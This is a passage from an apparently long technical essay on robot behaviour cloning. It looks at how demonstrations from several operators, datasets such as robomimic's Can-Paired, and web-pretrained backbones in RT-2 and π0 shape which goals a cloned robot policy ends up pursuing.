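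At $t=0$ this is 0.5 wherever the point lies. For a point at $x=0.3$ it rises to 0.77 at $t=0.5$ and is nearly 1 at $t=0.9$. The average that the network predicts therefore shifts from the middle towards the right-hand route over the steps. In the same way, noise that starts on the left ends up at the left-hand route. Diffusion policies work similarly. Their training adds noise to recorded movements, and the network learns to remove it over a series of steps.

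The worst operators' data hurt robomimic's memoryless policy even though it too had the five-curve output, so averaging does not explain the harm. One possible cause is the constant switching between methods that slowed the clone in Zhan and colleagues' maze, and another is hesitation. For example, the best operators might descend at once from a point above the nut, while the worst wait there for 19 steps and descend on the 20th. One passage of each kind would leave 21 recorded moments at that point, only two of which show a descent. A memoryless clone would then descend with probability 2/21 at each step, and in 5% of cases it would still be waiting after 30 steps, longer than any operator did. With even half a second of memory, a policy could detect that it had waited and descend. Mandlekar and colleagues list dependence on past events among the difficulties of human data, but they did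 not test either explanation separately.

They did test the mixture output, by replacing it with a single predicted action in the history-dependent policy. Success on the six-operator version of Transport fell by a relative 58%. This fits the averaging account, although Transport also demands precision, which matters too.

### The 2025 challenge

Until recently, researchers usually attributed the success of diffusion and flow policies to their ability to represent several modes. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation by training the same networks with flow matching and with plain squared error. The two versions did about equally well on most of 28 benchmarks. Flow matching was better by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, and these were tasks that need precision, such as Tool Hang and Transport. Pan and colleagues think much of the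 supposed advantage arose because earlier studies had often given diffusion and flow policies better networks than their rivals.

Pan and colleagues also looked for the modes directly. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, and the left and right routes are equally good from a position on the block's axis of symmetry. Flow policies sampled repeatedly from that position all went to one side. They then replaced each sampled action with the mean of 64 samples. If the samples had been split between two routes, the policy should have failed badly, as it does with the obstacle. Success fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T, and from 80% to 76% on Tool Hang.

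Pan and colleagues also recorded a new dataset for Tool Hang from a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation, which removes any disagreement between demonstrations. Flow matching still did better than squared error, by 72% to 64%, compared with 78% to 58% on the human data. The gap shrank from 20 points to 8, though they describe the narrowing as slight. Several modes in the data can't explain the whole gap, but on these figures variation in the human data may account for a good part of it on this task.

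Their own explanation is that refining an action in steps helps if training supervises every step and adds some noise. To show this, they built a policy with only two steps. The first predicts an action from the situation. The second learns to recover a recorded action from a version with 10% noise mixed in. When the robot runs, this second step refines the first step's output. Both steps are trained with squared error, and neither represents a choice between routes. In a version of π0 further trained on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 130 tasks, the two-step policy succeeded in 82.2% of attempts on the hardest of four test suites, compared with 81.6% for flow matching and 78.0% for plain squared error.

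Pan and colleagues explain why the squared-error policies don't crash into obstacles. A situation consists of many measurements and demonstrations are few, so two operators almost never record conflicting actions in the same situation. If one operator carried the nut left from one position and another carried it right from a position a centimetre away, the network can learn both actions and switch between them as the nut's position changes. In a simulated kitchen where the demonstrators did the chores in different orders, squared-error policies produced about as many different orders as flow policies did.

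Research on diffusion policies has since reached a similar conclusion. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) reports that such policies often concentrate on one mode per observation. It attributes this to datasets that pair each recorded observation with only the course of action the demonstrator took next, pairs that a large network nearly memorises with enough training. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) treats the loss of modes as a fault. It compares how often each route occurs in balanced demonstrations with how often the trained policy takes it, and changes how training assigns noise to actions so that the policy keeps the alternatives.

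If hardly any two recorded moments look alike, each operator's weight $p(k\mid s)$ in the mixture formula is close to 0 or 1 almost everywhere. The clone then resembles a patchwork, using one operator's method for one position of the nut and another's for the next, depending on who happened to record each position. But demonstrations do overlap in some places. *PRISM* (2026) describes Push-T demonstrations as splitting between left and right near the middle of the T's top edge and mostly agreeing near its corners. Pan and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for large-scale pretraining, where thousands of hours of recordings may overlap much more.

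### Inconsistent operators on real robots

Uneven operator skill is still a problem in recent datasets. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) notes that novices move more slowly than experts, make more errors and produce less stable demonstrations, and that BridgeData V2, a collection of over 60,000 recorded movements, still contains poor demonstrations. Operators also improve with practice. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) reports that six operators working from a screen went from roughly 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030 within five to seven weeks. A dataset collected over that period contains demonstrations from each operator at several skill levels.

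The team also measured how much of an operator's clumsiness a policy copies. It further trained π0.5 on four sets of 100 demonstrations in which first one arm and then the other moved a block. In the four sets, 0%, 20%, 50% and 80% of the demonstrations contained pauses and detours. From the cleanest set to the worst, the wrist's path grew by 0.215 m in the demonstrations and by 0.194 m in the policy's attempts, so the policy copied about 90% of the added distance. It copied only 45% of the added jerk, a measure of sudden changes in acceleration. The policy smoothed out much of the shakiness but still took the detours, and it needed 32.6 seconds to finish instead of 25.3.

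The operators didn't intend to move the block further than necessary. The Maniformer paper attributes many such detours to the equipment, for instance when the video lags and the operator notices an overshoot too late. In a simulated reaching task with a 2 cm target, an extra delay of 200 milliseconds raised the average completion time from about 13 to 26 seconds. A habit that a policy copies from an operator may therefore have started as a defect in the controls.

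In another of the team's experiments, the operator had to pick up a block outside the robot's view, using the nearer arm. An operator standing in the room could see the block and reached for it directly. The robot's cameras did not show the block, so the operator's sensible, consistent choices looked random in the data. The trained policy chose the correct arm in 50% of 30 trials, no better than guessing. When the operator instead made the robot lean over and look before choosing, the resulting policy chose correctly every time and completed the task in 60% of trials, compared with 33% for the first policy. These experiments covered few tasks and one model, and some rest on a single training run.

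The preference for the nearer arm was the same in both sets of recordings, but only one set included the information the operator used to choose. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) describes the same problem for robot hands. Operators act on what their display shows them, so if the policy's input lacks those cues, their demonstrations can appear inconsistent in the training data even when they acted consistently.

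### Preference or error

Operators who perform the same task can differ in aim, habit or skill. In the Square task, one operator might lower the nut slowly because they also want to avoid knocking the rod. Another might always approach from the left out of habit, which works as well as any other approach, and a third might miss the nut by mistake and have to try again. A clone that mixes two operators' habits can still serve their shared aim, but one that mixes two aims may serve neither. Cloning copies aims, habits and mistakes alike, so we would need another way to tell them apart.

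Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate what a person wants from how they act on it. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions, with all the person's biases and mistakes. Together these produce the person's policy, $p(R)=\pi$. Their theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward $R$, some planner gives $p(R)=\pi$. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore the reward and always output $\pi$.

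Take an operator who always passes the obstacle on the left. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

1. The operator wants nothing, and goes left regardless.
2. The operator wants to go left, and always picks the action with the highest reward.
3. The operator wants to avoid going left, and always picks the action with the lowest reward.

More recordings would not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume complete knowledge of what the person does in every situation. They argue that preferring the simplest explanation would not help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward, and find that explanations like these three are among the simplest. A realistic account of someone's wishes and weaknesses takes a longer program, and it has a counterpart of about the same length in which the person wants the exact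 opposite and plans the opposite way. This part of the argument is not a full proof, because program length depends on the programming language, and the result holds only for languages they consider reasonable.

Cloning avoids the problem by copying $\pi$ without inferring $p$ or $R$. For the same reason, it can't determine whose intentions the copy carries.

In practice, people do tell preferences from errors, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions about what others want and how they fail, which they call normative because observation alone can't supply them. We can also ask the operators, or look up the task they were given. Robomimic's analysis relies on such an assumption. Mandlekar and colleagues use a demonstration's length as a proxy for its quality, which makes sense if the operators wanted to place the nut quickly.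 An operator who took 18 seconds to be careful would look just like one who took 18 seconds because they struggled with the controls. For another dataset, Can-Paired, the researchers set the aims in advance by having one operator deliberately succeed at the task and then deliberately fail.

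## One operator with two opposed aims: the Can-Paired dataset

For Can-Paired, one experienced operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions. The operator picks up the drink can in both, then places it in the correct bin in one and tosses it out of the robot's workspace in the other. The movements up to the grasp are similar, so a policy has little to distinguish the two demonstrations by until the can is in the gripper.

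Mandlekar and colleagues made the dataset to test offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings labelled with rewards, without practice on the robot. Here the reward marks whether the can is in the right bin. They expected algorithms that use the reward to separate the good recordings from the bad ones and succeed nearly every time. A hundred successful demonstrations are enough for that, since history-dependent cloning trained on that many is almost perfect at this task. Cloning ignores the reward, so its training does not favour one ending over the other.

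The table compares the results with those from 200 demonstrations in which an experienced operator always aimed for the bin.

| Method | Uses the reward | Operator always aims for the bin | Can-Paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless cloning | No | 95.3% | 64.0% |
| History-dependent cloning | No | 100.0% | 70.0% |
| Hierarchical cloning | No | 100.0% | 70.7% |
| IRIS | Yes | 100.0% | 75.3% |
| BCQ | Yes | 88.7% | 44.7% |
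| CQL | Yes | 38.0% | 6.0% |

Hierarchical cloning uses one network to propose a situation to reach soon and another to produce the movements to get there. IRIS does the same but makes several proposals and picks the one with the highest estimated future reward. BCQ and CQL are offline reinforcement-learning methods that choose individual actions by estimated reward.

The reward helped much less than Mandlekar and colleagues expected. IRIS scored only 4.6 points higher than hierarchical cloning, which is the same method without the reward and whose own scores varied by about 5 points across training runs. BCQ and CQL did worse than plain cloning. But CQL succeeded in only 38.0% of attempts even when trained on demonstrations in which the operator always aimed for the bin, so most of its failures on Can-Paired may be due to poor grasping or handling. The success rate counts both a fumbled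 grasp and a clean toss as failures.

### Why the clones scored above 50%

A clone that reproduced the operator's choices perfectly would place the can in half of its attempts. The two plain clones scored higher, at 64.0% for the memoryless one and 70.0% for the history-dependent one. Most of the excess over 50% could come from keeping only the best of 40 tests, which also inflated the scores on the nut-placing task. Choosing the best test would raise a true success rate of 50% to about 65%, and one of 55% to about 70%. The memoryless clone's score is therefore what we would expect from an even split, and a slight preference for the bin would explain the history-dependent clone's score.

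This is inferred from the scoring rule; Mandlekar and colleagues did not measure it on Can-Paired. In other tests, they found that picking the final version of a policy, or the one that best predicts held-out recordings, lowers success by a relative 10% to 100%. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, reran robomimic's training on the nut-placing task with the two best operators' recordings. The best-version rule gave 61% success, while the final versions succeeded in 55% of attempts, even though they learned from 100 demonstrations instead of 90. These figures come from separate training runs, so scoring may not explain the whole gap. *NEEDLEWORK* (2026) still reports the best result from tests made during training.

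The highest score may not be due to luck alone, because each of the 40 tests scores a different version of the network, and some versions may really favour the bin. If they do, whoever keeps the highest-scoring version adds a preference for placing the can, even though the recordings are evenly balanced.

Retries could also raise the true success rate. Putting the can in the right bin ends the attempt as a success, but a weak toss may drop the can back where it started, letting the robot try again. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot places and tosses equally often, placing never fails, and one toss in five drops the can back. The success rate $S$ then satisfies $S = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times S$, which gives 55.6%.

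### Two aims in one person

Can-Paired has one operator with two opposed aims, so counting operators does not tell us how many aims went into the data. The formula for a mixture of operators' aims still works if $k$ numbers the aims instead of the operators. While the arm approaches the can, "place" and "toss" each have a weight of about one half and require nearly the same movements. After the grasp, the paths separate, and one weight goes to 1 and the other to 0 once the arm's position shows where the can is going.

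The operator had a further aim that explains the other two. They tossed the can because the researchers needed failures for a test set. The policy cannot carry this aim, because someone who tosses a can out of irritation might make the same movements. The aim was also fulfilled once the recordings were complete, so the trained robot adds nothing to the test set when it tosses a can. The researchers count that attempt as a failure.

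Labelling each episode as a success or a failure would also lose the operator's aim. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) trains policies on 50 successful and 50 failed attempts to lift a cube by remote control. An accidental drop and a deliberate one would both get the label "failed".

The movements themselves don't make placing the can a better ending than tossing it. The same 200 recordings could have been used to train a robot that throws cans away if the researchers had attached the reward to the tosses instead. If each episode had come with an instruction, such as "place the can" or "throw the can away", the user could have chosen between the operator's two aims. Without a reward or an instruction, something else has to determine how each attempt ends.

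### A corridor of seven cells

We can work out what happens in a small example, a corridor with cells numbered 1 to 7 from left to right. In half the demonstrations, a person walks from the right end to the left end, and in the other half, from left to right. Nobody turns back. We then start a clone at cell 4, the middle cell, and let it walk until it reaches either end.

A memoryless clone sees only the cell it is in. In every inner cell, half of the recorded moments show a step to the left and half a step to the right, so the clone picks a direction at random each time. Let $h(x)$ be the average number of steps it needs from cell $x$. It takes one step and is then equally likely to be in either neighbouring cell:

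$$h(x)=1+\tfrac12 h(x-1)+\tfrac12 h(x+1),\qquad h(1)=h(7)=0$$

The solution is $h(x)=(x-1)(7-x)$, which gives $h(4)=9$. Either kind of demonstrator needs only 3 steps from the middle. The clone finishes in 3 steps in a quarter of its runs and is still walking after 9 steps in 32% of them.

If the clone also sees its last step, it keeps its direction once it has one, because in the recordings a step to the left is always followed by another step to the left. Its first step is harder to predict. Everyone in the recordings walked to cell 4, in the middle, so no recording shows what to do there without a previous step. The clone's first step from there depends on how the network generalises.

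We can remove this gap by letting all demonstrations start in the middle, half going left and half going right. The clone then picks its first step at random, with even odds, and keeps going in that direction until it reaches the end, always in 3 steps total. It doesn't need memory for this, because only people heading left ever entered cells 2 and 3, so the cell determines the direction.

Can-Paired resembles this last version, because the paths follow the same route up to the grasp and then separate. The history-dependent clone clears its memory every half second, so it probably relies on the arm's position and latest movement to finish a toss it has started. A memoryless clone can also use the position. This fits the finding that memory improved scores about as little with opposed aims (6 points) as without them (5 points), though the memoryless clone's scores on Can-Paired varied by 9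 points across runs.

### The clone's own steps as evidence

When position alone doesn't reveal the direction, the clone has to rely on its past steps. What it learns from the recordings is how people who took those steps usually continued. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the steps so far came from demonstrator $k$:

$$p(k\mid\tau)\;\propto\; p(k)\prod_{t}\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $\tau$ is the history of the run, and the product covers all actions so far. Zhan and colleagues give these weights for a clone with history.

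Suppose a demonstrator steps towards their chosen end with probability 0.9 and otherwise slips and steps the other way. Before the first step, the demonstrator is equally likely to be heading left or right. After one step to the left, the probability that they are heading left is 0.9, so the next step goes left with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two steps to the left, these probabilities rise to 0.988 and 0.89.

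These numbers are correct if a person took the steps. A person who steps left is usually heading for the left end, so the step is evidence of their aim. The clone stepped left because of a random draw, so its step is not evidence that anybody in this run is heading left, but the calculation still treats it as evidence.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call such mistakes self-delusions. They argue that a model should treat its own past actions as causal interventions, meaning that something outside the modelled process set them. An intervention has effects but is not evidence about the action's usual causes, just as you learn nothing about the weather by pushing a barometer's needle to "rain".

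Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from recordings that leave out what the expert was told. If the model has to choose, it picks either box with probability 0.5. But in the recordings the prize was in whichever box was opened, so the model then predicts a prize with certainty:

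$$P(\text{prize}\mid \text{box 1})=1,\qquad P(\text{prize}\mid do(\text{box 1}))=\tfrac12$$

The notation $do$ marks an intervention. The probability of one half is the right one for a box that the model picked at random.

The mistake can grow with each step. Ortega and colleagues also consider five slot machines, of which the best pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. A recorded expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose an imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third of their previous value (0.25/0.75). But if the imitator also treats its own choice as evidence, it multiplies the odds by 6 (0.6/0.1). The odds therefore double, and each loss makes the imitator more likely to choose the same machine again.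 In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds, imitators that made this mistake settled mostly on a wrong machine. Imitators that treated their choices as interventions mostly played the best machine by the end of all three runs.

The same error does no harm in the corridor, because a demonstrator's aim affects only their steps and is unrelated to anything in the corridor that the clone might predict wrongly. Ortega and colleagues trace self-delusions to hidden factors that obscure how actions and observations are related, and the corridor has no such factor.

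Correcting the error in the corridor would slow the clone down. If the clone treated its own steps as interventions, both aims would keep a probability of 0.5, because nothing else in the corridor is evidence for either. It would then choose its direction afresh at every step and again need 9 steps on average. Because it treats its steps as evidence, it produces the same walks as the demonstrators, in the same proportions.

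This changes if the aim depends on something in the world. Suppose a parcel lies at one end, and the demonstrators knew which end but the clone cannot see it. The clone would still walk straight to an end, but half the time it would be the wrong one. The robot in the Maniformer experiment had a similar problem because it chose an arm without seeing where the block was.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to which agent a model is imitating. In its card game, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, and any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time. All other sequences lose. Among players who choose at random, 1/8 win with three diamonds and 1/4 win after starting with a heart. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a heart two times out of three.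 If it started with a diamond, it would go on to choose diamonds and win every time, since that is what winners who started with a diamond did. It still usually starts with a heart, because random players who start with a diamond usually choose a heart later and lose.

Douglas and colleagues show that further training on a model's own attempts can correct such errors. They trained a small network to open a simulated padlock with 15 switches, using games by players who knew the code. The code for five of the switches changed in every game, and the network didn't have access to it, yet it predicted that the lock would open once it had flipped them. After further training on its own games, labelled as successes or failures, a measure of this mistake fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its accuracy hardly changed, going from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still didn't have the code.

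In the correction Ortega and colleagues propose, an expert says during training what they would have done after each of the model's own actions. Cloning from a fixed set of recordings can't include this, because the recordings contain only what people did after their own actions. Ortega and colleagues considered it an open problem to train an imitator correctly from recordings alone.

### Does the committed run have a goal?

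Suppose that all demonstrations start in the middle, and the clone has turned left and is walking towards cell 1. Someone who thinks cloned policies only imitate would say that the clone has no goal of its own. It repeats the walk of people who wanted to reach the left end, and it keeps going left because none of them turned back. A random draw decided which walk it would repeat, and the same network may walk right if we start it again. On this view, a system that wanted to reach the left end would not head for the right end half the time.

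A critic would answer that a run can have a goal even if the policy has no lasting preference, just as a person can want different things on different days. After the first step, we can correctly predict every remaining step by assuming that the robot is heading for the left end. If we assumed instead that it carries an even mixture of two aims, we would expect a random choice at each step. If successful prediction is enough to ascribe a goal, this run has a single goal and not a mixture. Nobody chose that goal for this run, since the demonstrators who walked left chose the left end for their own walks and no user asked the robot to go there.

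We could learn more about what the clone is pursuing by disturbing the run. Suppose it has reached cell 3 on its way left, and somebody moves it to cell 5. A person who wanted to reach the left end would walk back. If the clone relies on its position, it will go right, because everyone who entered cell 5 in the recordings was heading right. If it relies on its last step, it will keep going left and reach the left end. Training doesn't determine which of these it does, because position and direction always agree in the recordings. Both kinds of clone behave identically until somebody disturbs them.

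The critic is right about the undisturbed run if prediction is the standard, and the defender is right that the policy as a whole favours neither end. A formal measure of goal-directedness could support either of them, perhaps depending on whether it scores single runs or the whole mixture. But the defender also concedes that the operator's intentions did not settle where this run would go, since they supplied two possible destinations and chance selected one. When a robot trained on Can-Paired carries the can past the bin and tosses it away, it does what the operator meant to do in 100 recordings, but nobody decided that it should toss this can.

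## RT-2: targets that no operator was asked to reach

The operator who recorded Can-Paired intended both endings. RT-2's operators demonstrated how to move objects, but the policy sometimes moved a can to a place where nobody had ever asked them to put one, such as a picture of Taylor Swift.

In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) built the policy from two existing vision-language models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E. Most of these models' training data came from WebLI, a collection of about 10 billion images paired with text in 109 languages. The models' developers used only the best-matched 10% of the image-text pairs.

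RT-2 represents each robot action as text, in a string of eight whole numbers. One marks the end of the attempt, three give the gripper's shift in position, three give its rotation, and one gives how far it opens. The team divided the range of each continuous quantity into 256 equal steps. If sideways shifts ran from −10 to 10 cm, for instance, the number 153 would stand for a shift of about 2 cm.

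The team then trained the models on robot demonstrations and the original web data together, a method they call co-fine-tuning. Robot data made up about half of the mix for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E. On both kinds of data, the models learned to predict the next piece of text. In a robot recording, that text represents the operator's next movement. In the web data, it is what somebody wrote about a picture. RT-2 is therefore a clone of both the people who operated the robots and the people who wrote the web text.

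The demonstrations came from an earlier project, described in *RT-1* (2022). Over 17 months, operators recorded about 130,000 demonstrations with 13 robots in office kitchens. They stood within sight of the robot and moved its arm with two virtual-reality remotes. For each episode, a program drew an instruction at random from a list that the researchers wrote. The operator received the instruction through the robot, along with directions for rearranging the objects beforehand, and decided only how to carry out the task. Of the 744 instructions, 130 were to pick something up and 337 were to move one object near another, as in "move pepsi can near rxbar blueberry".

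### Thirty-eight commands outside the robot data

To test what the web data added, Brohan and colleagues wrote 38 commands that required knowledge absent from the robot recordings. Ten involved symbols ("push coke can on top of heart"). Another 22 needed some reasoning and involved simple sums, company logos, nutrition, matching colours or commands in other languages. In the remaining six, the robot had to move a can to a celebrity or to a person the command described. Each policy made 190 attempts, five per command. The team ran the policies one after another under the same conditions.

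The RT-2 paper compares two versions of the model with RT-1, the policy from the earlier project, and with a policy built on VC-1, a network pretrained to process images for robots. All four learned from the same robot recordings. The table gives success rates, including separate results for familiar tasks and for unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms.

| Policy | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar objects and places | Symbols | Reasoning | People |
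|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC-1 | 63% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 13% |
| RT-1 | 92% | 32% | 16% | 16% | 20% |
| RT-2 with PaLM-E (12 billion weights) | 93% | 62% | 36% | 43% | 43% |
| RT-2 with PaLI-X (55 billion weights) | 91% | 62% | 82% | 46% | 53% |

On familiar tasks, RT-2 did no better than RT-1. Its advantage appeared only where the operators had not shown what to do.

The two versions of RT-2 also performed differently, although they had the same operators. The policy succeeded in 40 of 50 attempts with symbols when it was built on PaLI-X, but in only 17 when it was built on PaLM-E. The backbone clearly mattered, though PaLI-X is also the larger model. PaLM-E did better in arithmetic, with 7 successes in 20 attempts against 5 for PaLI-X. Brohan and colleagues credit PaLM-E's pretraining data, but a difference that small could easily be luck.

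### Moving a can to the person with glasses

For the command "move coke can to person with glasses", RT-2 receives the camera image and the question "what action should the robot take to", followed by the command. It outputs eight numbers, the arm moves slightly, and the cycle repeats with a new image, one to three times a second in the largest version.

We can describe its behaviour as a choice of target followed by a movement. If $s$ is the scene, $\ell$ the command and $g$ a possible target, then

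$$\pi(a\mid s,\ell)=\sum_g p(g\mid s,\ell)\,\pi(a\mid s,g)$$

Suppose there are two pictures, the person in the left one wears glasses, and operators moving a can started left 95% of the time when the target was on the left and 5% of the time when it was on the right. A policy that can't tell which picture fits the command gives each a probability of 0.5, so it starts left with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. If the backbone raises the probability of the left picture to 0.9, the policy starts left with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. The operators' habits are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what people on the web wrote about pictures of people wearing glasses.

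RT-2 has no separate part for each factor, so the formula describes only its behaviour. But the two factors can fail separately. In tests on a different robot that pushes objects around a table, a smaller RT-2 moved to the correct object, a pen, but then let it roll off the edge. That robot's recordings showed only a small set of blocks, which don't roll like a pen. Brohan and colleagues also found that web data gave the robot no new movements. A variant of RT-2 could work out that a rock would serve as a hammer, but the policy did poorly at using tools.

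*How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (2025) makes the same division measurable. Its robot has to pick up the correct emoji from several, and its success rate is the rate of correct movement multiplied by the rate of correct recognition. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) keeps the movements in its tests simple, so that a failure indicates lost understanding. If RT-2's 91% success on familiar tasks is roughly its rate of correct movement, then its 53% success with people implies that it chose the right picture in about 58% of attempts (0.53/0.91).

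### π0 without its backbone

RT-1 is a poor stand-in for an RT-2 without web knowledge, because it has only 35 million weights, a different design, and its own pretrained image network and sentence encoder. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, made a closer comparison by training π0, which has PaliGemma as its backbone, and π0-small, which has no pretrained vision-language model.

The robot had to clear a table, set a table and bag groceries, with ten trials per task. In some trials it got only the overall command, such as "bag the groceries". In others, a person told it step by step which object to pick up and where to put it. π0 followed these step-by-step commands much more accurately than π0-small and did its tasks better with them, while π0-small did no better overall.

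The backbone therefore also affects how much the user can influence what the robot does. A person who wanted the coffee in the bag before the spaghetti could direct π0 to pack them in that order. With π0-small, the same commands changed the outcome less, and the packing order depended more on what operators had usually done in such a scene. In further trials, a separate vision-language model gave π0 the step-by-step commands. Its commands also helped, though less than a person's, and no user had chosen the individual steps.

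Black and colleagues caution that π0 is also much larger than π0-small, with 3.3 billion weights against 470 million. They could not separate the effect of size from that of pretraining, because pretraining helps make such a large network practical to train. π0-small still has pretrained image encoders, so the comparison doesn't remove all web knowledge either.

Brohan and colleagues did compare training methods at a constant size. An RT-2 with 5 billion weights averaged 42% on unfamiliar objects and places when it started from the pretrained model and learned only from robot data, but 9% when trained from scratch. RT-1, which is more than a hundred times smaller, scored 32% after training on the same robot recordings. Much of the from-scratch network's failure must therefore come from the difficulty of training a large network on so little data, and not from missing knowledge about the world.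 Continuing to train on web data alongside the robot data raised the pretrained model's score from 42% to 44% at 5 billion weights, and from 52% to 63% at 55 billion.

### What survives robot training

If robot training erases the backbone's associations, the choice of target depends more on what the operators did. Several recent tests found severe losses. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) asked PaliGemma and two policies built on it questions about pictures. PaliGemma answered 53.8% correctly, compared with 8.2% for π0.5 and 9.9% for π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs its actions as tokens. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that after training on robot data alone, another backbone, Qwen3-VL, fell from 88.87% to 0.04% on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about the objects in a picture. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary picture questions did not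 prevent the damage.

These scores partly measure whether the network can still answer in words. Guessing would get about half of the POPE questions right, so a score near zero suggests that the network no longer gave usable answers. It might still tell the objects apart, and a robot can move towards the right object without being able to write a sentence. Aissi and colleagues found that π0.5's captions were incoherent but still contained fitting words such as "Kitchen pan".

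*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) tests knowledge through behaviour, which is closer to what matters here. It found that simple physical and perceptual knowledge still guides what current VLAs do, but also found evidence of a marked drop compared with the original backbones on tasks that demand more knowledge. Recognising a celebrity or a healthy snack probably belongs with these harder tasks.

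Engineers can limit the loss. In π0, the training signal from the newly added action expert also changes the backbone. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, blocks that signal, and the resulting policy follows instructions better than π0. According to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026), the company's later π0.6 uses this method. *Actions as Language* (2025) instead describes the robot's movements in ordinary language, so learning them requires only small changes to the backbone. In more than 800 trials on real robots, this preserved enough knowledge for the policy to handle unfamiliar tasks and follow instructions in several languages.

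Aissi and colleagues repaired π0.5 after training by blending PaliGemma's original weights back in. The blended model answered 48.7% of the picture questions and still succeeded in 88% to 93% of attempts on three sets of simulated tasks. This shows that one network can hold both the operators' movements and most of the web's associations. It doesn't prove that π0.5 had kept that knowledge, since the blending put it back from outside.

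Even where web knowledge survives, it may not affect every task. Kadam and Parsa note that in tests of π0.5, web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot data, and that its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant. This fits RT-2's results, where the backbone helped with new targets but not with familiar tasks.

### Who decides what counts as a drink

RT-2 counts against the claim that a cloned policy carries only its operators' intentions. It can move a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, though no operator intended anything about her. A defender of the claim can reply that the goal came from the user, who wants the can next to her picture. The backbone identifies the picture, and the movements learned from the operators get the can there. On this account, the backbone supplies information rather than a goal, as a dictionary does for someone looking up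 a word.

The reply works in cases like this one because only one picture fits the description. If the robot moves the can to a different picture, the user can say that the robot made a mistake. But the user is not an operator, so a defender who gives this reply keeps the claim that the policy has no goals of its own and gives up the claim that its purposes come from its operators.

The operators demonstrated whatever the robot announced, so they always meant to follow the instruction, and it is fair to say that RT-2 copied this general intention from them. But the intention doesn't explain why the robot goes to one picture and not another, because it doesn't determine what the instructions refer to.

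The reply also depends on the command controlling what the robot does. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) argues that VLAs tend to predict actions from visual input and ignore the instruction. If a recorded scene always comes with the same instruction, a policy can ignore the instruction without doing worse on the cloning objective. Drawing RT-1's instructions at random probably reduced this problem. Instructions that contradict the demonstrations are a harder test, and the π0.7 case, discussed later, includes them.

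When a command is vague, the user's goal may leave several outcomes open. Brohan and colleagues trained a variant of RT-2 to write a short plan before its action numbers. Given the command "Bring me a drink", it planned to pick up a can of 7UP. A user who wanted water could object to that plan. If the user would have accepted any drink, the plan fit the user's goal, but the choice of 7UP over other drinks came from the backbone's associations.

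Brohan and colleagues illustrate this variant's training data by pairing "I'm hungry", which doesn't ask for anything, with the plan "pick rxbar chocolate". If that pair was actually in the data, the person who wrote it had already decided how the robot should respond to hunger, so the goal came from an annotator, not the web.

The RT-2 paper gives no success rates for this variant. The closest figures are for the nutrition commands in the main test, such as "get me a healthy snack". RT-2 with PaLI-X succeeded in 12 of 25 attempts, and RT-1 in 8. This difference is much weaker evidence for the influence of web knowledge than the results with symbols.

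Whether an association learned from the web reflects someone's intention depends on what its author was doing. Someone who captions a photo "Taylor Swift" wants readers to know who is in it and has no view on where a can should go, so the caption gives the policy knowledge but no goal. Someone who writes an advertisement recommending energy drinks to tired people does want tired people to drink them. The variant that plans chose an energy drink as the best drink for a tired person. If advertising contributed to that association, the robot did what an advertiser wanted.

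Even an article that criticises the habit of drinking energy drinks when tired could strengthen the association between the two, because the network is trained to predict the words whatever their author intended. The intentions of web authors therefore helped shape RT-2's choices, but the choices need not serve those intentions. Brohan and colleagues did want web knowledge to help select the robot's targets, and they mixed the training data for that purpose. But they did not choose how the robot would interpret each request, so a tired user may get an energy drink that neither they nor the user had in mind.

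## π0: what selecting the demonstrations adds

The people who wrote web captions influenced RT-2 without knowing that a robot would learn from them, whereas a curator deliberately influences a policy by deciding which episodes it learns from and how much each one counts. Physical Intelligence made such decisions in both stages of training π0 in 2024.

### Varied data first, fluent data second

In the first stage, pretraining, Black and colleagues wanted as many tasks as possible and varied behaviour within each. They used 903 million timesteps of the company's own recordings, 797 million of them from two-armed robots. Each timestep is one observation and the 50 actions that followed it. The recordings covered 68 broadly defined tasks; clearing a table, for example, is one task whatever dishes and rubbish are on it. Open datasets made up 9.1% of the training mixture.

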